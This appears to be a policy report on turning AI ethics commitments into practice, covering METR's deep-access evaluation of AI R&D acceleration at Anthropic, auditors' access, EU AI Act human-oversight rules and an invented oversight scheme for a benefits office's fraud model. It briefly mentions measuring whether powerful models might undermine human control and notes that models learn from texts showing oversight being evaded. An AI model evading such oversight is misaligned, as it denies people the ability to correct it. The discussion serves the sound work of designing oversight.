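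Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. An auditor could also write tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. Contracts can penalize disclosure, as they do in financial auditing.

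In 2018, Think 20, a network of research institutes that advises the G20 governments, proposed a compromise it called "algorithmic verifiability". Companies would disclose enough information for outsiders to assess an algorithm's effects, but they wouldn't have to share its code. This suits machine learning quite well, because the code that runs a trained model reveals little about how the model treats people. The auditor of the fraud model would learn far more from test claims and investigation results.

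The weakness of this idea is that someone must decide how much information is enough, and companies have an interest in setting the limit low. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its outputs. Casper and colleagues, who report the claim, call it unsubstantiated. If an auditor can't ask for more information when a result puzzles her, she may be able to verify only what the company expected her to find.

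### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave unusually deep access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for human control because faster progress leaves people less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

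Outside evaluators often get much less access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to query the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

With the deeper access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

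METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that it seemed plausible that the company had passed a factor of 2 overall (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Someone with only the public report could not have noticed this difference. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

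The public, however, saw little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

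Anthropic said that the cuts were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a report about the dangers of rapid progress shouldn't help competitors go faster. It also serves Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as a substitute for full publication, in which evaluators see the sensitive material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

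Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and found in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether METR chose the right one. A second evaluator or a public authority could check METR's reasoning without publishing the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic.

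An auditor with deep access also needs a standard to check against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. The auditor of the fraud model can count flags and compare them with a limit set in advance, but METR's staff had to decide what to measure and then judge for themselves how worrying the answer was.

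## Why do charter commitments often fail to reach engineering?

In many organisations, nobody decides what a charter commitment requires the software to do, who checks it and what happens if it fails. The sentence "AI remains under human control", for example, doesn't set a limit, so an auditor has nothing to compare a model's flags with.

The simplest way for a code of ethics to affect engineering is for developers to read it and act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether this happens in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, before most AI charters existed. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's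 culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly on any dilemma, but the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. On a question about collecting users' data, 56% of the people who saw the code chose one option, compared with 42% of the others, and the study was too small to show whether that gap was due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the study measured only what the code added to a general appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

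Remembering a scandal seemed to have more effect. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen affair, in which software detected emissions tests and cheated on them. None of the 19 said they would write such software, while some of their classmates did. The 19 may already have cared more about ethics, but a real case also gives developers an example they can recognise in their own work.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

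*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 100 of the studies report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract to apply. For example, a developer can't tell from the words "human control" in a charter whether the payment system should wait for a caseworker.

People also struggle with concrete tools, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. More than 120 of the studies found that even staff responsible for this work often lacked the necessary training. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Researchers at one technology organisation set out to improve its templates and checklists, but *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports that practitioners'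 resistance to using them was the more pressing problem.

Commercial pressure is another explanation with at least as much support. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams often have to fit their checks into a product's launch schedule, so they test for bias only superficially. Startups find it even harder to spare the time.

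But people who care deeply about the purpose of their work also disagree about what that purpose requires. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One investigator saw personal data as something to exploit to find victims. Another participant's organisation ran a chatbot for potential victims and collected as little data as possible in case an abuser was watching. Both wanted to protect the same people, so removing the profit motive wouldn't have made them build the same system.

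Organisations can also leave responsibility to each other. One developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology, because its creator couldn't know how people would use it. In the invented benefits office, the software company could say that the office decides what happens after a flag, and the office could reply that it didn't design the model. A named owner would help only if she has the authority and knowledge to act. Industry professionals quoted in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that compliance teams often lack the technical expertise to assess AI risks, and that engineers may not understand the legal requirements.

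Even a capable owner may lack information that a supplier holds. Deng and colleagues point out that a company auditing its system for bias may need sensitive data held by another company. Similarly, neither the software company nor the benefits office could trace an unfair pattern in the fraud model to its cause without the other's records. This obstacle looks easier to remove than most because the office can demand the information before signing the contract.

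The lack of a penalty also matters. In all four surveys in the review that compared principles, practitioners ranked privacy first. Privacy also has the most established law behind it, and practitioners often cite the risk of breaking the law to persuade managers to pay for this work. But penalties can produce paperwork instead of change. After the United States banned discrimination at work, many employers adopted formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, even where little else had changed.

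Finally, commitments can conflict. The chatbot for trafficking victims has no accounts, doesn't record internet addresses and resets a session after two hours of inactivity. That protects a user from an abuser, but it would make it hard for an auditor to learn whether the chatbot repeatedly gave someone bad advice. At the benefits office, a full log helps an auditor reconstruct why the model flagged a tenant, but it also creates another record of her income, her address and the office's suspicions. If a charter promises both privacy and audits without saying how to balance them, whoever configures the log has to decide.

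Of these explanations, the lack of an owner with real authority is probably the most important. Such an owner could define the vague words, demand information from the supplier and settle the conflicts, but would still need time and money, which commercial pressure can limit.

The situation has improved somewhat. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe more dedicated roles and more routine testing than earlier ones, and some employees now have documentation among their performance targets. But most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. The review left out studies that covered only the public sector, so it applies less directly to a benefits office. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI.

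### When no required document mentions the policy

The US Department of Defense doesn't have to make a profit, and it has published principles for AI. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether such principles reach the people who buy its software. They followed a hypothetical programme to acquire an AI system that recommends targets through the planning phase. At each step, they checked which documents the programme had to produce and what they had to contain. For comparison, they did the same for conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

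The department has guidance on who is accountable for an AI system and how people should supervise and override it, but this guidance is in separate documents about responsible AI. The main instruction for buying software doesn't require an oversight plan, or a review before development begins to confirm that operators can override the system. Managers can add these themselves, but one who doesn't know the guidance could pass every required review without them.

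Lugo and Davis therefore rated the support for human oversight as "partial", as they did for data governance, for cybersecurity and traceability, and for maintaining the system after delivery. Only testing had "explicit" support. Every programme must write a test strategy, and detailed guidance from the department's AI office explains what the strategy should cover for an AI system. The flight planner needed less special guidance because its users can check a route against known fuel and weather data.

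The study assessed written policy, not real programmes, and one author made all the ratings. Some programme offices may arrange good oversight without being told to. Still, the contrast with testing suggests that an easy remedy is to put the requirement into a document that people already have to complete. The benefits office could add a question about overrides to the form its director signs before buying software.

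### Can principles make AI ethical?

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, many of which resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that principles work reasonably well in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests, whereas a company's developers answer to their employer. Doctors also have long experience of what good practice requires, much of it gained from terrible failures, and they have ethics committees and professional bodies that turn principles into rules for particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence, but a software engineer expelled by the ACM can usually keep working, because most countries don't require software engineers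 to have a licence.

Mittelstadt thinks that without these conditions, agreement on words like "fairness" can hide disagreements that appear only when someone has to build something. A tenant and a finance director might both support human control, then find out that they meant different things by it when the office has to decide whether to keep paying rent during a fraud check.

Mittelstadt also cites research on professional codes in general, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This fits the ACM experiment's result, since participants read a code that nobody was going to enforce.

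One objection is that hospitals face financial pressure too, and medical ethics hasn't prevented every abuse. Mittelstadt accepts this but replies that strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients to profit. If that is right, much of medicine's success comes from regulation more than from shared principles.

One defence of charters is that they prepare the way for law. Koulu notes that non-binding texts can encourage binding ones by describing early on the problems that legislators should address. Mittelstadt partly agrees: a principled approach could count as successful, he writes, if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. But he warns that companies' voluntary promises give politicians a reason not to regulate. Charters could have either effect, so it helps to trace what happened to one commitment.

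### Human oversight from guideline to law

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which no organisation had to follow. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". The group described people as in the loop, on the loop or "in command". Being in command meant that people could oversee a system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when to use it.

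In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission included human oversight among its ideas for binding rules. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, with human oversight in Article 14. The final Act, published in July 2024, kept the article, and its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines.

Article 14 changed the commitment by replacing the three labels with a list of things an overseer must be able to do. Once the article applies, authorities can punish a provider that doesn't make those things possible. But the broad idea of being in command largely disappeared, because the article doesn't require anyone to review a system's effects on society.

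In this case, a principle did contribute to a law. The guidelines may not have been essential, since the GDPR already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. The Act also falls short of what Mittelstadt had in mind. It gives the software company duties about the design of its system, but it doesn't require the company to put the tenant's interests first, as a doctor must with a patient.

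Koulu warned that once human oversight defines people's legal rights and duties, it becomes harder to question whether overseers can do what the law expects of them. A weak assumption in a charter can therefore end up in a statute.

### The missing technical standards

Article 14 still doesn't specify what an engineer should build. "Effective" oversight of the fraud model might require a stop button, a delay before payments stop or a second reviewer. The EU leaves such details to *harmonised standards*, European technical standards linked to particular legal requirements. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume its system meets the matching requirement. A provider may use other methods but must then show that they are good enough. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the EU's model depends on these standards being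 completed.

The technical standards for the EU's AI Act are very late. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

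The quality management standard may help the software company assign responsibilities and keep its procedures in order, but it doesn't specify how to oversee a fraud model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a separate draft standard, prEN 18229-1, intended to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. Its drafters also have to deal with agents built on language models, whose training texts include many examples of people and machines evading oversight.

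The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of these delays. On a sympathetic reading, providers needed the time. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what Article 14 required, and authorities in two countries might have judged the same design differently. Small companies would have struggled most, because they can't easily pay for legal advice or a redesign.

On a less sympathetic reading, the legislators only postponed the problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU bought itself more time. She objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. The tenant could object to the delay for the opposite reason, because she has to wait longer for protection and the duties may be just as unclear when they take effect.

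The sympathetic reading is convincing for duties that depend on technical detail, such as the design of an override, but much less so for the office's duty to tell the tenant that it used a high-risk system, which requires a sentence in a letter. The legislators postponed both to fixed dates, so providers may face the same uncertainty in December 2027 if the standards bodies miss another deadline.

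### A translation for the benefits office

The benefits office can decide what its own promise means without waiting for a standard. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions an organisation can answer, such as who is responsible for oversight and at which stages it takes place. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes checks, including whether a human operator can take control at any time.

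These are useful, but a caseworker can have an override and rarely use it well. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override, not that one be present. The office should therefore test its caseworkers' decisions as well as its software. The table gives an invented translation.

| Part | What the office writes down |
|---|---|
| Promise | "AI remains under human control" |
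| Requirement | No flag stops a payment until a caseworker has examined the file and recorded her reason |
| Test of the software | It blocks every attempt to stop a flagged payment without a recorded decision |
| Test of the caseworkers | Each month they review 100 old flags mixed in with the new ones. They must overturn at least 25 of the 50 wrong flags and uphold at least 40 of the 50 right ones |
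| Evidence | The model's version, the score, the data the caseworker saw, her decision and reason, and all test results, kept for 12 months |
| Owner | The head of housing benefits, by name, with a deputy. Internal auditors run the tests |
| Switching off | The office stops using the model if a flag stops any payment without a decision, or if the caseworkers fail their test two months in a row |

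The caseworkers have to meet both marks because they could otherwise pass by overturning everything. The mark for wrong flags, 25 out of 50, allows for luck. Caseworkers who can spot 60% of wrong flags would still overturn fewer than 25 about one month in 17. If their ability fell to 40%, they would reach 25 by luck about one month in ten. Waiting for two failures in a row makes the office unlikely to switch off the model because of bad luck, but a real decline will last at least two months before the office acts.

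The test adds 100 files, which take eight hours to review at 4.8 minutes each. That is a fifth of the 40 hours the office has set aside for reviews. Unless the office pays for more hours, the time for each file falls to four minutes, and the test makes the reviews worse. The owner therefore needs control of the budget, because otherwise everyone will blame her for problems she has no power to fix.

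The office also has to choose carefully what evidence it keeps. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet a recording requirement without supporting oversight. An entry that reads "approved, 10:42" proves only that someone clicked a button. Recording what the caseworker saw and why she made her decision is more useful, but it means keeping more data about tenants and staff. The office could compromise by deleting the entries after 12 months, and it should replace the names in the old files it uses for testing.

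Switching off the model would be expensive too, because random checks would find far fewer wrongly paid claims. The head of housing benefits would be under pressure to find a reason to keep it running, so the office should agree in advance on the condition for switching it off. The auditors, who don't have to meet her targets, should announce when that condition has been met. The office also needs a plan for checking claims without the model, or nobody will dare to turn it off.

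### What the translation loses

The charter seems to promise control over every decision, but the test accepts many mistakes. Caseworkers would pass if they overturned exactly half of the wrong flags, and 175 people with valid claims would still face an investigation each month. A tenants' group could hardly argue against "human control", but now that the number is visible, it can argue that 175 is too many.

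The people who approved the charter didn't necessarily approve that number. Mittelstadt argues that agreement on a principle doesn't justify the more specific rules people derive from it, so each step needs its own justification. The office would have to explain why it chose 25 out of 50 instead of 40, because the promise of human control wouldn't justify that choice.

The translation also covers only part of control. It tests whether caseworkers can correct the fraud model, but not whether the office should use the model at all. The office's chatbot and agent would need their own translations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe a similar narrowing in the investigator's approach to responsible AI, which was to "label it, audit it, validate it". Those checks can make the results more reliable, but they don't determine whether anyone should have collected the data. Similarly, the office could pass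 its test every month with a model that treats finding a job and moving house as grounds for suspicion.

Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the old files and take more care over them, which would make the test overstate how well they handle real claims. The office could make the files harder to spot, but it can't be sure that nobody will recognise them.

The tenants have had no part in this. A researcher who helped develop a screening tool for workers told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that meeting real users could quickly change a project's direction. Tenants might care less about the overturn rate than about getting a phone call before the caseworker decides, which the office's table does not require.
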